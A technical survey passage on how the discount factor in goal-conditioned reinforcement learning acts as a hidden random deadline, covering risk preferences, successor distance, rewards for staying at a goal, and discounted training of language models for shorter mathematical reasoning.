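At the other extreme, as γ approaches 0, only the earliest possible arrival matters. If m is the first step at which the agent has any chance of arriving, then

E[γ^T] ≈ P(T = m) × γ^m.

When γ is below one in a million, a one-in-a-million chance of arriving at step 5 scores higher than certain arrival at step 6. Koenig and Simmons describe the limit as γ approaches 0 as planning as though "nature acts like a friend", meaning that every random event turns out in the agent's favour. If two policies have the same earliest possible arrival time, the one more likely to arrive then ranks higher.

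The table shows the certain delay equivalent of each route, in steps. The lowest number in each column is the agent's choice.

| Route | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5.2 | 6.0 | 15.5 | 110.3 | infinite |
| Coin flip | 6.0 | 11.6 | 37.2 | 44.2 | 45 |
| Detour | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At γ = 0.5, Coin flip's late arrivals add almost nothing to its score, so it scores about the same as a route that takes 5 steps and fails half the time. At γ = 0.999, the order is reversed and matches the success-first ranking.

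A discounting agent may risk failure even when it has a certain way to succeed. Koenig and Liu show that this can happen both when the agent receives a reward at the goal and when it incurs a penalty for each step. Without discounting, the step penalty rules it out. The agent takes such a risk only if the problem contains a dead end. Koenig and Simmons note that if some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state, the policy that maximises E[γ^T] is also certain to reach it, for any γ. In a problem with finitely many states, an agent that never reaches the goal eventually circles among states worth 0, and could do better by heading for the goal.

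This suggests a fix for problems with avoidable dead ends. Before planning, the designer can delete every state from which no policy is certain to succeed, along with any action that might lead to one. Koenig and Liu developed such a method for standard planners. Of the three routes, it would remove Sprint. The agent would still choose Coin flip over Detour at γ = 0.99, because deletion removes the risk of failure without changing the agent's attitude to time.

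### Preferences and errors

Goal-reaching agents can disagree because they have different objectives or because their estimates are wrong. If they would still choose differently when given the exact distribution of T for every policy, their objectives differ.

The choice between Sprint and Detour is a matter of preference. Both agents can know that Sprint takes 5 steps and fails 10% of the time, so more data will not make them agree. The choice between Coin flip and Detour is also a matter of preference, though people may not share the taste for gambling with time. Such gambling can help in some tasks. Koenig and Simmons imagine a robot in a race to find a coffee pot, whose designer cares only about winning and suspects that rival robots are slightly faster. A plan with a variable finishing time then gives the robot a better chance of winning than a steady plan with the same average.

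By contrast, the agent in Akella's trap example makes an error because its learned distances leave out failed trips. With the correct distribution, all three objectives favour the safe action. *ChronoSRL* has a similar example with two actions that take exactly 200 steps when they succeed, one succeeding 90% of the time and the other 10%. Learning from successes alone gives both actions the same distance. At γ = 0.99, their discounted values equal those of certain arrival after 210 and 429 steps.

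Preference and error can also occur together. In the teleporter example from Chowdhury and colleagues, Transitive RL estimates 2 steps for a trip that takes 6.5 on average. The risk preference that comes with discounting at γ = 0.99 explains only 0.1 of this 4.5-step gap, and the other 4.4 steps are error. An agent with accurate estimates and a γ near 0 would also judge the trip by its luckiest outcome, but the designer could correct that by raising γ, whereas Transitive RL would estimate 2 steps at any γ.

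People can also misinterpret a correct value. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* calls its converted values expected step distances, which is accurate in a deterministic environment, but when arrival times are random, the conversion gives C instead. A search can still use accurate values of C to choose a route, but they are not safe for budgeting steps. A robot with enough battery for 40 steps appears able to complete Coin flip, which converts to 37.2 steps, but half the time it would run out of power 45 steps short of the goal.

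## How the discount factor sets a deadline

Any discount factor γ below 1 puts the agent under time pressure. The agent behaves as if the episode could end at each step with probability 1−γ and it had to reach the goal before then. Designers often choose γ for other reasons, either to keep sums finite or because the value worked on a similar task.

### A clock that can stop at any step

Let N be the number of steps that the clock allows, which is at least t with probability γ^t, as the first section noted. N has a geometric distribution, which *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) also uses to treat discounting as a random time horizon. If the clock runs independently of the agent, the chance of arriving in time is

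P(T ≤ N) = Σ P(T = t) × P(N ≥ t) = Σ P(T = t) × γ^t = E[γ^T].

The sum covers only finite arrival times, because an agent that never arrives always misses the deadline. The discounted arrival value is therefore the probability that the agent reaches the goal before a random deadline. For an agent that stays at the goal once it arrives, log occupancy is the logarithm of this probability.

A discount factor γ acts as a random deadline that arrives on average at step 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The deadline's half-life, the number of steps within which it has an even chance of arriving, is log 2 / log(1/γ), or about 69 and 693 steps. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) therefore calls it a mistake to describe discounted problems as having an infinite horizon, as researchers often do.

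A random deadline has different effects from a fixed deadline equal to its average. At γ = 0.99, about one deadline in ten falls within the first 10 steps and one in twenty falls after step 300. Suppose the real deadline is fixed at 50 steps and a designer sets γ = 0.98, which gives an average deadline of 50. Of the three routes in the first section, only Detour is certain to arrive in time, since it always takes 40 steps. But its discounted arrival value is 0.45, against 0.81 for Sprint, so the agent takes Sprint, which fails 10% of the time.

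The expected time left before the random deadline also stays the same as the agent travels. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has travelled for 60 steps before the deadline arrives still has 100 more on average. With a fixed deadline, the agent may need to change its route as time runs out.

A constant γ also implies the same chance of interruption at every step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that this can make γ an inaccurate model of interruptions that depend on the agent's state or actions. For example, a constant γ can model a supervisor who is equally likely to call the robot away at any step, but not a battery that drains faster on slopes.

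Discounting creates a deadline only if the agent gets its reward sooner by arriving sooner. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares two cases. If every episode lasts exactly H steps and the agent collects its reward at the end, every success is weighted by γ^H, so discounting does not change which policy is best. If the episode ends on arrival, the discounted objective favours earlier success.

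If episodes last at most H steps, discounting gives each successful run a weight between γ^H and 1. The policy with the highest discounted value therefore has a success probability at least γ^H times the best possible. For H = 100, this guaranteed fraction is 37% at γ = 0.99 and 90% at γ = 0.999. Setting γ to 1 removes the bias toward faster runs, and the total reward stays finite because the episode ends.

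### The price of a step

Suppose a cautious route always arrives at step n, while a faster one arrives s steps earlier but only with probability q. The agent prefers the faster route if

q × γ^(n−s) > γ^n, or equivalently q > γ^s.

Route length affects the agent's choice only through the difference in steps between the two routes. Sprint takes 35 fewer steps than Detour, and 0.99^35 is 0.703, so at γ = 0.99 the agent will accept a relative cut of up to 30% in its chance of success to save those steps. At γ = 0.999 it will accept a cut of only 3.4%.

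| Discount factor | Average deadline (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Largest cut in success accepted to save 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 97.5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 30% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 3.4% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.35% |

The same rate applies to anything that multiplies the discounted arrival value. Yang and colleagues choose goals for exploration by dividing this value by the number of times the agent has visited the goal. At γ = 0.99, in a deterministic environment, a goal with half as many visits as the agent's current state is worth a trip of up to 69 steps. They describe −log γ as an exchange rate between distance and rarity that needs no separate tuning, but warn that changing it also changes the horizon over which the agent learns values.

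The agent's choice among the three routes changes as γ rises. Detour overtakes Coin flip when γ^35 exceeds (1 + γ^80)/2, at about γ = 0.9937. Detour overtakes Sprint when γ^35 exceeds 0.9, at about γ = 0.9970.

| Discount factor | Average deadline (steps) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9937 | under 159 | Sprint, Coin flip, Detour |
| 0.9937 to 0.9970 | 159 to 333 | Sprint, Detour, Coin flip |
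| 0.9970 to 0.9972 | 333 to 359 | Detour, Sprint, Coin flip |
| Above 0.9972 | over 359 | Detour, Coin flip, Sprint |

The agent chooses Detour, which takes 40 steps, over a 10% risk of failure only if the average deadline is more than eight times Detour's length. An effective horizon of 100 steps is therefore too short, although a designer might expect it to be ample.

A discounted value still gives some guarantee about a fixed time limit, through Yang and colleagues' bound from the first section, P(T ≤ n) ≥ E[γ^T] − γ^(n+1). Their proof also contains a tighter bound, which divides the right-hand side by 1 − γ^(n+1). At γ = 0.99, this raises Sprint's guaranteed chance of arriving within 100 steps from 49% to 77%, against a true probability of 90%. For Detour, the tighter bound guarantees only 48%, although Detour always arrives within 100 steps. A designer who relies on the bound will therefore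 underrate slow, reliable routes the most.

### Steps and seconds

The discount applies once per step, so the deadline in seconds depends on how long a step lasts. If a robot acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 gives an average deadline of 10 seconds. If it acts twenty times a second with the same γ, the deadline falls to 5 seconds. To keep the 10-second deadline, an engineer has to replace γ with its square root, about 0.995.

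This can change the agent's behaviour. Suppose γ is 0.998 and each step lasts a tenth of a second, so the average deadline is 50 seconds and the agent takes Detour. After the engineer halves the step, each route takes the same number of seconds but twice as many steps. Sprint now saves 70 steps, and 0.998^70 is 0.87, which is less than Sprint's success probability of 0.9. The agent therefore switches to Sprint and fails 10% of the time, even though the task and the robot are the same.

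*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a paper on industrial control, recommends choosing γ from the expected lifetime of the process. In its example, a controller adjusts a process once an hour, and the process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ has to be about 0.999998. With γ = 0.99, the controller would plan as though the process had about four days left.

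### The same deadline in a step penalty

Designers often describe an agent that receives a reward of −1 per step as a shortest-path agent. As the first section showed, with γ below 1 such an agent in fact maximises E[γ^T], because its expected total reward is

−(1 − E[γ^T]) / (1−γ).

It therefore has the same hidden deadline as an agent that receives a single reward on arrival.

The weight γ^t is the chance that the clock is still running after t steps, so the discounted penalty is the average number of steps until the agent arrives or the clock stops, whichever comes first. At γ = 0.99, this average is 14.4 steps for Sprint, 31.2 for Coin flip and 33.1 for Detour. Discounting also sets a finite penalty for failure, though nobody chose its size. An agent stuck in a dead end from the start loses only 100 points.

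These totals are misleading if read as travel times. Detour takes 40 steps, not 33, and Sprint appears to be the quickest route although its expected time is infinite.

### How close to 1 is close enough

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use the deadline to train language models to solve mathematics problems with shorter written reasoning. Each token the model writes is a step, up to a maximum length. A program checks the final answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Discounting gives shorter correct answers a higher reward, whereas without it a correct answer would have the same reward at 100 tokens as at 1,000.

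The theory relies on Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every γ between some threshold below 1 and 1 itself. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, when episodes have a maximum length and the only reward is 1 for success, every Blackwell optimal policy maximizes the probability of success. Among the policies that do so, it also has the shortest successful runs on average.

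The proof uses nearly the same approximation for γ close to 1 as the previous section, and bounds its error. If episodes last at most H steps, the error is at most (H−1)(H−2)/2 × (1−γ)². As γ approaches 1, this bound shrinks faster than the success and speed terms, so the error cannot change the ranking those terms give.

Their small example has three policies. Two always succeed, in slightly more than three steps on average, and the third takes only two steps but succeeds with probability p. Suppose p is 0.9, and the quicker of the two reliable policies takes three steps 80% of the time and four steps otherwise. This policy is best when γ is between about 0.915 and 1, and the unreliable one is best at lower values. At γ = 1 the two reliable policies tie, even though one is quicker.

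They also prove that a threshold below 1 exists whenever the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. Each policy's value is a polynomial in γ, and two different polynomials can cross only a finite number of times, so the ranking stays the same between the last crossing and 1. For the three routes, the threshold is 0.9970, above which Detour always ranks higher than Sprint.

However, the theorem does not specify which γ to use. The threshold depends on the task and the available policies, and it moves closer to 1 when a faster policy is almost as reliable as the best one. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general formula for a safe γ, but its values are far too close to 1 for practical use. For a problem with ten states, a single starting state and transition probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the formula requires 1−γ to be below about 10^(−553).

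To choose γ in practice, they trained a model without discounting, then lowered γ step by step in a bisection search until training accuracy began to fall below the undiscounted level. A value found this way is safe only for the problems and the model used in the search. For a finite set of problems, the common threshold is the highest of the individual thresholds, so adding one difficult problem can make a previously safe γ unsafe.

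### Tests on language models

Ayoub and colleagues had to modify plain discounting in several ways. They discounted the reward for correctness but not a second reward for correct formatting, and counted only the reasoning tokens when applying the discount. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out tags that the checking program needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

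Training could also push the model towards short answers too quickly, so that it stopped early and lost its ability to reason. Penalizing the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself kept the changes gradual. The discounted models were also allowed more attempts where necessary, so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens.

The table shows two models' results on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with ten evaluations per run.

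| Test and model | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Length without discounting (tokens) | Length with discounting (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

Two models with about 14 billion parameters gave similar results on four other mathematics tests. Their answers became 14% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell by about 1 point or less in the other two.

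On each of these tasks, some γ shortened answers with almost no loss of accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues reported only settings whose training accuracy had matched or exceeded that of the undiscounted run, so these results do not show that discounting preserves accuracy in general. When they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, stronger discounting reliably shortened answers on GSM8K but could reduce accuracy.

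A small change in the discount factor can greatly change how much accuracy is worth giving up for shorter answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B saved about 48 tokens per answer. That saving would justify losing up to 4.6% of correct answers at γ = 0.999, and about 0.5% at γ = 0.9999. A discount factor that seems very close to 1 for a robot in a maze can still give a model that writes hundreds of tokens a strong incentive to cut corners.

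The theorem also explains only part of the drop in answer length. A wrong answer has a reward of 0 at any length, so discounting does not directly reward shortening it. Three quarters of Llama's answers on MATH were wrong, yet its average length fell by more than 20%, so the wrong answers almost certainly became shorter too. This suggests that the model learned to give shorter answers in general.

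### The discount factor as a speed control

If a designer wants a faster agent, lowering γ seems the obvious method. Experiments outside language modelling show that it is an unreliable one.

*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* includes a test in which a simulated car must drive to a point on a plane. The agent controls the car's acceleration and how fast the wheel turns, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Akella compared the agent that maximises the likelihood of the goal with two versions of TD3, a standard learning algorithm. One version was rewarded only for success, and the other for progress at every step. The comparison also included a planner that knew the exact physics.

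| Method | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal likelihood | 85% | 37.5 |
| TD3, reward only for success | 80% | 59.3 |
| TD3, reward for progress | 100% | 20.1 |
| Planner with exact physics | 100% | 18.5 |

Akella concludes that the discount factor encodes some urgency but is "insufficient in practice", though the objective may not be at fault. If the averages are treated as fixed arrival times, arriving at step 20.1 has a discounted value of 0.82 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.69 for arriving at step 37.5, before counting failures. The goal-likelihood agent therefore appears to have done worse on its own objective. That objective also rewards staying at the target, so braking might explain part of the delay, but more likely the agent failed to learn the fast policy its objective favours. Saving one step raises the discounted value by only 1% at γ = 0.99, and a learned critic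 can easily miss a difference that small.

A lower γ can even make the agent slower. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) studies a grid called WindyCliff. The start and the goal are 20 cells apart on the bottom row, and the cells between them are a cliff. After each move, wind has a 0.5% chance of pushing the agent three cells down. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal. If it falls, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. Zhou and colleagues computed the best policy for several values of γ and found that at smaller values it took longer routes, well away from the cliff.

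The three routes showed the opposite pattern, with a low γ favouring the risky Sprint. The patterns differ because Sprint's dead end carries no penalty beyond the lost chance of reaching the goal, and a low γ makes a distant goal worth little anyway. On WindyCliff, a fall has its own large penalty and can happen on the next move, while the goal is at least 22 moves away. At γ = 0.5, the goal is worth about 0.000005 points at the start, while a 0.5% risk of falling on the next move lowers the expected return by half a point. At γ = 0.99, the goal is worth about 8 points, so arriving sooner is worth some risk.

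Zhou and colleagues tested values of γ only up to 0.99, and the trend can't continue to γ = 1. Without discounting, the goal would be worth 10 points however late the agent arrived, so only the number of falls would matter and the agent would again keep its distance from the cliff. Raising γ can therefore speed the agent up over one range and slow it down over another, even within a single task.

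In the same study, Zhou and colleagues interrupted training without setting a deadline. They sent the agent back to the start with a fixed probability at each step, much like the clock. But the agent did not update its values after a reset, so it never learned to treat the interruption as a failure. In WindyCliff, resets sped up learning without changing the best policy, whereas changing γ altered the best policy and barely affected the speed of learning.

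Designers also choose γ to make learning easier. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the deadline is short, progress towards a distant goal barely changes the value. Its agents learn from recorded data, with a reward of −1 per step. At γ = 0.99, moving 25 steps closer to a goal that is 100 steps away raises the value by 10.5 points. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, the same progress raises it by 0.001 points, far too little for a network to detect reliably.

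One remedy is to treat k steps as one step with one discount, which makes the deadline k times as long. But a large k blurs the differences between nearby states. Dutenhefner and colleagues calculate that the best k is roughly −d × log γ for a goal d steps away, or about 10 for a goal 1,000 steps away at γ = 0.99. In separately trained networks, the best k also grew with distance in every maze they tested. Their method therefore trains one network for many values of k and combines the results. On average, it succeeded 7 percentage points more often than the best method with a fixed k, even though that method's k was chosen separately for each task.

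They still had to choose γ, and tuned it separately for each task by success rate. Of the 13 maze tasks, five did best at γ = 0.98, five at 0.99 and three at 0.995. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.995 cut success from 79% to 2% when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a giant maze, but increased it from 10% to 68% when a simulated humanoid had to combine short recorded trips in a maze of the same size.

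The best γ for a task therefore depended on what the agent could learn from the data, not on how urgent the task was. These numbers also don't measure the effect of the deadline alone, because γ also controlled how the method sampled the jump length k during training. The average k was 50 steps at γ = 0.98 and 200 at γ = 0.995. In some datasets each recorded trip lasted only 200 steps, so many of the longer jumps ran past the end and had to be cut short. Dutenhefner and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the drop in success at 0.995.

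## Whether the agent should stay at the goal

In the last two sections, we assumed that the agent stays at the goal once it arrives. A real agent may instead pass through the goal, or leave and come back. Of the measures compared so far, this affects only occupancy, because the others depend only on the first arrival.

### What staying adds to the score

As the first section showed, the occupancy of a goal state g under a fixed policy is E[γ^T] times the self-occupancy of g. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

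log occupancy = log E[γ^T] + log self-occupancy.

Self-occupancy depends on how soon the agent is back at the goal. Let R be the number of steps from one visit to the next, with R = 1 if the agent stays for another step and R = ∞ if it never returns. An agent that starts at the goal earns 1−γ for the current step, and R steps later it is in the same position again. Its self-occupancy O therefore satisfies O = (1−γ) + E[γ^R] × O, which gives

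O = (1−γ) / (1 − E[γ^R]).

At γ = 0.99, O is 1 for an agent that never leaves, 0.055 for one that returns every 20 steps and 0.01 for one that never returns.

These differences are large compared with the effect of travel time. The logarithm of self-occupancy ranges from −4.61 to 0, while each step of delay lowers log occupancy by only about 0.01. An agent that visits the goal for one step and never returns therefore scores the same as one that arrives 458 steps later and stays.

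### Why a single goal state leaves the route unchanged

Even so, staying has no effect on the best route if the goal is one fully specified state and the agent finds the exact optimum. Let V(s, g) be the highest discounted arrival value that any policy achieves from s. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, one policy achieves this value from every state at once. If the agent has to leave g, the same policy also brings it back in the best way, so the agent only has to pick the action at g that leads to the best next states. Both factors then reach their maximum together, and

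best occupancy of g from s = V(s, g) × best self-occupancy of g.

The second factor is the same for every starting state and route, because every route ends in the same state g, with the same posture and speed. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking a slower route to try to arrive in a better state.

The result can fail when we compare two imperfect policies. One may reach g sooner but spend so little time there afterwards that its occupancy is lower. However, if the agent chooses its next action and then follows a fixed policy, self-occupancy multiplies every action's value by the same number, so it cannot change which action is best.

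Self-occupancy can still affect how an agent trades one goal against another. Averaging occupancy over goals multiplies each goal's arrival value by its self-occupancy. At γ = 0.99, a goal where the agent can stay may count 100 times as much as one it can only pass through. Averaging log occupancy instead removes this extra weight, because a fixed self-occupancy then adds a constant for each goal.

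### Successor distance

Myers and colleagues use the factorisation to turn occupancy into a distance. Minus the logarithm of occupancy is not a distance itself, because it is not 0 from a state to itself unless the agent can stay there. Their example is a chain of three states, 1 → 2 → 3, where the agent passes through state 2 and stays in state 3. At γ = 0.99, the occupancy from state 1 is 0.0099 for state 2 and 0.98 for state 3. Judged by occupancy, state 2 seems about a hundred times harder to reach than state 3, although the agent has to pass through state 2 to get to state 3.

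The successor distance corrects this by dividing out self-occupancy:

d(s, g) = min over policies of log [self-occupancy of g / occupancy of g from s].

By the factorisation, the successor distance is −log V(s, g). In the chain, it is log(1/γ) for state 2 and 2 log(1/γ) for state 3, which are one step and two steps from the goal. In general, dividing the successor distance by log(1/γ) gives the certain delay equivalent of the best policy. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) uses the corresponding formula for a fixed policy, −log E[γ^T], in which self-occupancy no longer appears. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that minimising successor distance corresponds to optimal goal-reaching with discount factor γ. Staying at g does not reduce the distance, because what the agent does there has no effect on when it first arrives.

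Successor distance satisfies the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random. As with expected time, the agent can reach g through a waypoint w. The time for the second leg does not depend on the time for the first, so the discounted arrival value of this route is at least V(s, w) × V(w, g), and more if the agent happens to cross g before reaching w. The best policy for g does at least as well, so V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g), and taking −log of both sides gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

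This fixes the problem in Akella's second example, where two legs of 1 step each added up to less than the 2.67 steps for the whole trip. At γ = 0.99, the successor distance is equivalent to 70 steps for each leg and 31 for the whole trip. The legs are long because the agent fails each one half the time, and the whole trip is shorter because the agent can take the safe side path instead.

Lemma 3.2 in the paper, which connects the distance to the value function Q, contains an error. It gives

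−d(s, a, g) = Q(s, a, g)/p(g) + c(g),

where c(g) depends only on the goal. The definition of successor distance instead implies

−d(s, a, g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log self-occupancy of g.

The lemma also identifies the action with the largest Q as the one with the largest distance, when it should be the one with the smallest. The proof in the appendix starts from the exponential of the critic's score, which implies the missing logarithm, and in a 2025 follow-up Myers and colleagues write the distance as a difference of two logarithms. The lemma's conclusion is still right, because the action with the largest Q also has the largest log Q. But the printed formula implies that a fall in Q from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 40 times as much distance as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, when both add log 2, or about 69 steps at γ = 0.99.

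Myers and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot, using six fixed datasets from mazes. Their one-step method, which learns the successor distance directly, succeeded more often than contrastive reinforcement learning on all six. The largest gap was 74.5% to 54.1%, in a large maze. They used small networks, and their proofs cover only discrete states. The results support the idea that the triangle inequality helps learning, but success rates do not measure whether the robot stayed at the goal.

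### When the way of arriving matters

If the goal is a region, or leaves out part of the state such as speed, two routes can both succeed and leave the agent in different states. The factorisation then becomes

occupancy = E[γ^T × O(s_T)],

where s_T is the state in which the agent enters the region and O(s_T) is the occupancy of the region from there. Runs that never arrive count as 0. The second factor now depends on the route, so a slower approach can be worth the delay if it makes staying easier.

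Some methods assume that this dependence is small. *GCHR* assumes that an agent can move between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that these states have similar values for reaching other goals. Its examples include robots at the same location with different speeds. These assumptions are reasonable for a slow wheeled robot that can brake within a step or two, but much less so for a humanoid, which may be standing at the target or falling as it passes the target.

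Suppose two agents are certain to reach the goal region. Visitor enters at step 5, leaves after one step and returns every 20 steps. Stayer arrives at step 12 and never leaves.

| Agent | Success probability | Expected time to goal | Discounted arrival value (γ = 0.99) | Discounted occupancy (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 1 | 5 | 0.951 | 0.052 |
| Stayer | 1 | 12 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

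Visitor's occupancy is 0.951 × 0.055 = 0.052. To exceed Stayer's occupancy, it would have to spend at least 19 of every 20 steps in the region. A brief overshoot lowers occupancy much less. If Visitor left after one step but came back at step 13 and then stayed, its occupancy would be 0.887, slightly higher than Stayer's.

The preference for staying also depends on the discount factor. Below about γ = 0.80, Visitor has the higher occupancy because Stayer arrives seven steps later, and this delay lowers its discounted occupancy by more than staying raises it. An agent with a short enough effective horizon may therefore reach the goal sooner and leave, even though its objective counts time spent there.

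### Training a humanoid to stop

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* tests these effects most directly. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues start from the survival method described earlier, which predicts the chance of first arrival at each step. They note that minimising arrival time typically leads to bang-bang control, in which the agent pushes its motors to their limits and has no reason to slow down before the goal.

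Their solution is to count the agent as having arrived only if it matches a sequence of k goals on k consecutive steps. The hitting time is the first step of the first such run. An agent that enters the region and leaves before k steps have passed has not yet arrived. Setting k = 1 gives the original method.

The critic is trained on recorded sequences, which can describe k successive positions of a moving robot. When updating the policy, the algorithm evaluates the critic on a sequence that repeats one goal k times. The method therefore needs no new loss function, but the critic has to estimate how well the agent would stand still after training partly on sequences in which the agent moved.

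The experiments used simulated robots in episodes of 1,000 steps, with networks of varying depth. The humanoid showed most clearly that an agent can reach the goal without staying there. With k = 1, its success rate rose from below 40% with 4 layers to 100% with 32, but its time at the goal was negligible at every depth. It lunged at the target at full speed and fell on arrival. With k = 32 and 32 layers, it slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the goal.

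A robot arm that had to push a cube to a target behaved similarly. With k = 1, it hit the cube so hard that the cube slid through the target and out again, so the success rate was about 90% but the time at the goal was near zero. Setting k = 20 brought both measures close to their maximum.

But a four-legged ant in a maze did well without the requirement. With k = 1 and 32 layers, it succeeded every time and spent more than 800 steps at the goal. It ran slightly past the target and turned back, much as Visitor does in the version that returns at step 13. The ant is stable, so it loses only a few steps when it arrives too fast, whereas a humanoid that falls from arriving too fast cannot easily get up again.

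Lunging can have causes other than the first-arrival objective. The 4-layer humanoid that Wang and colleagues trained on occupancy also fell or threw itself at the target, probably because its network was too small to learn to walk. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues raised success to 100% with deeper networks, but the humanoid did not stay at the goal until they also raised k. This is good evidence that the objective was why the deeper agents did not stay.

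### How long a run of steps is enough

A run of 32 steps is only about 3% of an episode, and nothing after it affects the objective, so an agent could stand for 32 steps and then fall over. One reason it might keep standing is that the policy's only inputs are the current state and the goal, which don't include the number of steps already spent there. If the agent's posture is the same at step 33 as at step 32, it will choose its action in the same way.

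To measure how well this works, the paper defines an exit probability p_k. For each time step, it takes the chance that the agent is outside the goal, given that its first run of k steps began earlier, and p_k is the highest of these chances. If the episode lasts H steps and T_k is the extended hitting time, then

expected steps at the goal ≥ (1 − p_k) × (H − E[min(T_k, H)]).

For example, if an agent begins its run at the goal after 100 steps on average and has an exit probability of 0.43, it spends an average of at least 0.57 × 900 = 513 of 1,000 steps there.

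Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues measured an exit probability of 0.43 for a 16-layer humanoid with k = 32, in tests of 200 runs per setting. The probability was 0.75 at k = 16 and close to 1 for k up to 8, so small values of k made almost no difference. For the arm, it fell to 0.30 at k = 4 and to about 0 at k = 32, because a cube at rest tends to stay put. A designer therefore has to choose k for each robot, although the values 1, 20 and 32 were enough for all twelve tasks in the study.

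### Comparison with contrastive learning

The study also compared survival learning, using networks of up to 32 layers, with contrastive reinforcement learning, using up to 64. Survival learning spent substantially more time at the goal in 7 of the 12 environments. In the ant mazes, it typically spent 800 of 1,000 steps there, close to the maximum because crossing the maze takes about 200. The two methods performed similarly in most of the other environments. Contrastive learning did better on a harder pushing task, where the survival agent rarely touched the cube during exploration and so had little to learn from.

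When the researchers made the largest maze four times as big in each direction, survival learning still succeeded more than 80% of the time and contrastive learning less than 30%.

These results do not show that requiring k steps is a better objective than occupancy. Contrastive learning already aims at occupancy, which is what the comparison measures, apart from discounting. In the one maze where the paper tests k = 1 separately, the ant spent more than 800 steps at the goal without being required to stay, so the survival method's advantage there must come mainly from how the critic learns. On the humanoid and the arm, the two versions of the survival method differ only in k, so those results isolate the effect of requiring the agent to stay.

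### Success rate and time at the goal

Researchers usually score goal-reaching agents by success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent enters the goal region at least once, or by time at the goal, the number of steps it spends there. Bortkiewicz and colleagues report both and find that the best training method can depend on which measure is used. One of the critic losses they tested, adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, had one of the highest success rates, but its agents tended to stay at the goal for less time. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists the two measures separately.

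Neither the success rate nor the average number of steps at the goal is enough by itself. A humanoid with a 100% success rate might stand at the target or fall through it. An agent that averages 500 of 1,000 steps at the goal might always arrive halfway through the episode and stay, or it might arrive immediately and stay in half the episodes and never arrive in the rest.

The rule for ending a test matters too. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, compares stopping each run at success with continuing it to a fixed time limit. In the longer runs, robot arms sometimes completed the task and then undid it, a failure that tests miss if they stop at success.

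### When one visit is enough

Some tasks should end when the agent reaches the goal and others should not, as *A tale of two goals* (2025) points out. A robot that rings a doorbell has finished after one press, but an agent balancing a pole has to keep it upright until the episode ends.

Occupancy can be a poor objective for the doorbell. Suppose the robot can either press the bell once and leave or keep its finger on it. At γ = 0.99, the single press scores about 1% as much as holding the bell down. The robot would accept a delay of up to 458 steps, or a fall in its chance of success from 100% to just over 1%, to keep pressing. These numbers follow from the definition of occupancy and assume that the robot has to choose between the two options. If it can press the bell quickly and also hold it down, the only harm is that it never leaves.

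A designer can remove this incentive by treating the goal as absorbing, so that the first arrival counts as permanent. Ending the episode on arrival and giving no further reward can lead the agent to stay outside the goal if it also receives rewards nearby. *SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in spacecraft docking. It proves that, under this setup, if a state just outside the goal gives a positive reward at every step, staying there is better than entering the goal for any discount factor. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents that received positive rewards at every step also failed to complete their tasks.

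In the docking experiments, trained agents hovered outside the goal, and the safety rules seem to be the main reason. The baseline method cuts the agent's future rewards whenever it breaks a safety rule. One rule limits the spacecraft to 5 centimetres per second within half a metre of the dock, so entering this zone puts its future rewards at risk. The simulated satellite entered the docking corridor in only 3.7% of episodes and never completed the task. An agent trained without the rules docked more often than any other but broke them most, which suggests that the rules kept the satellite outside, rather than the reward for being near the dock.

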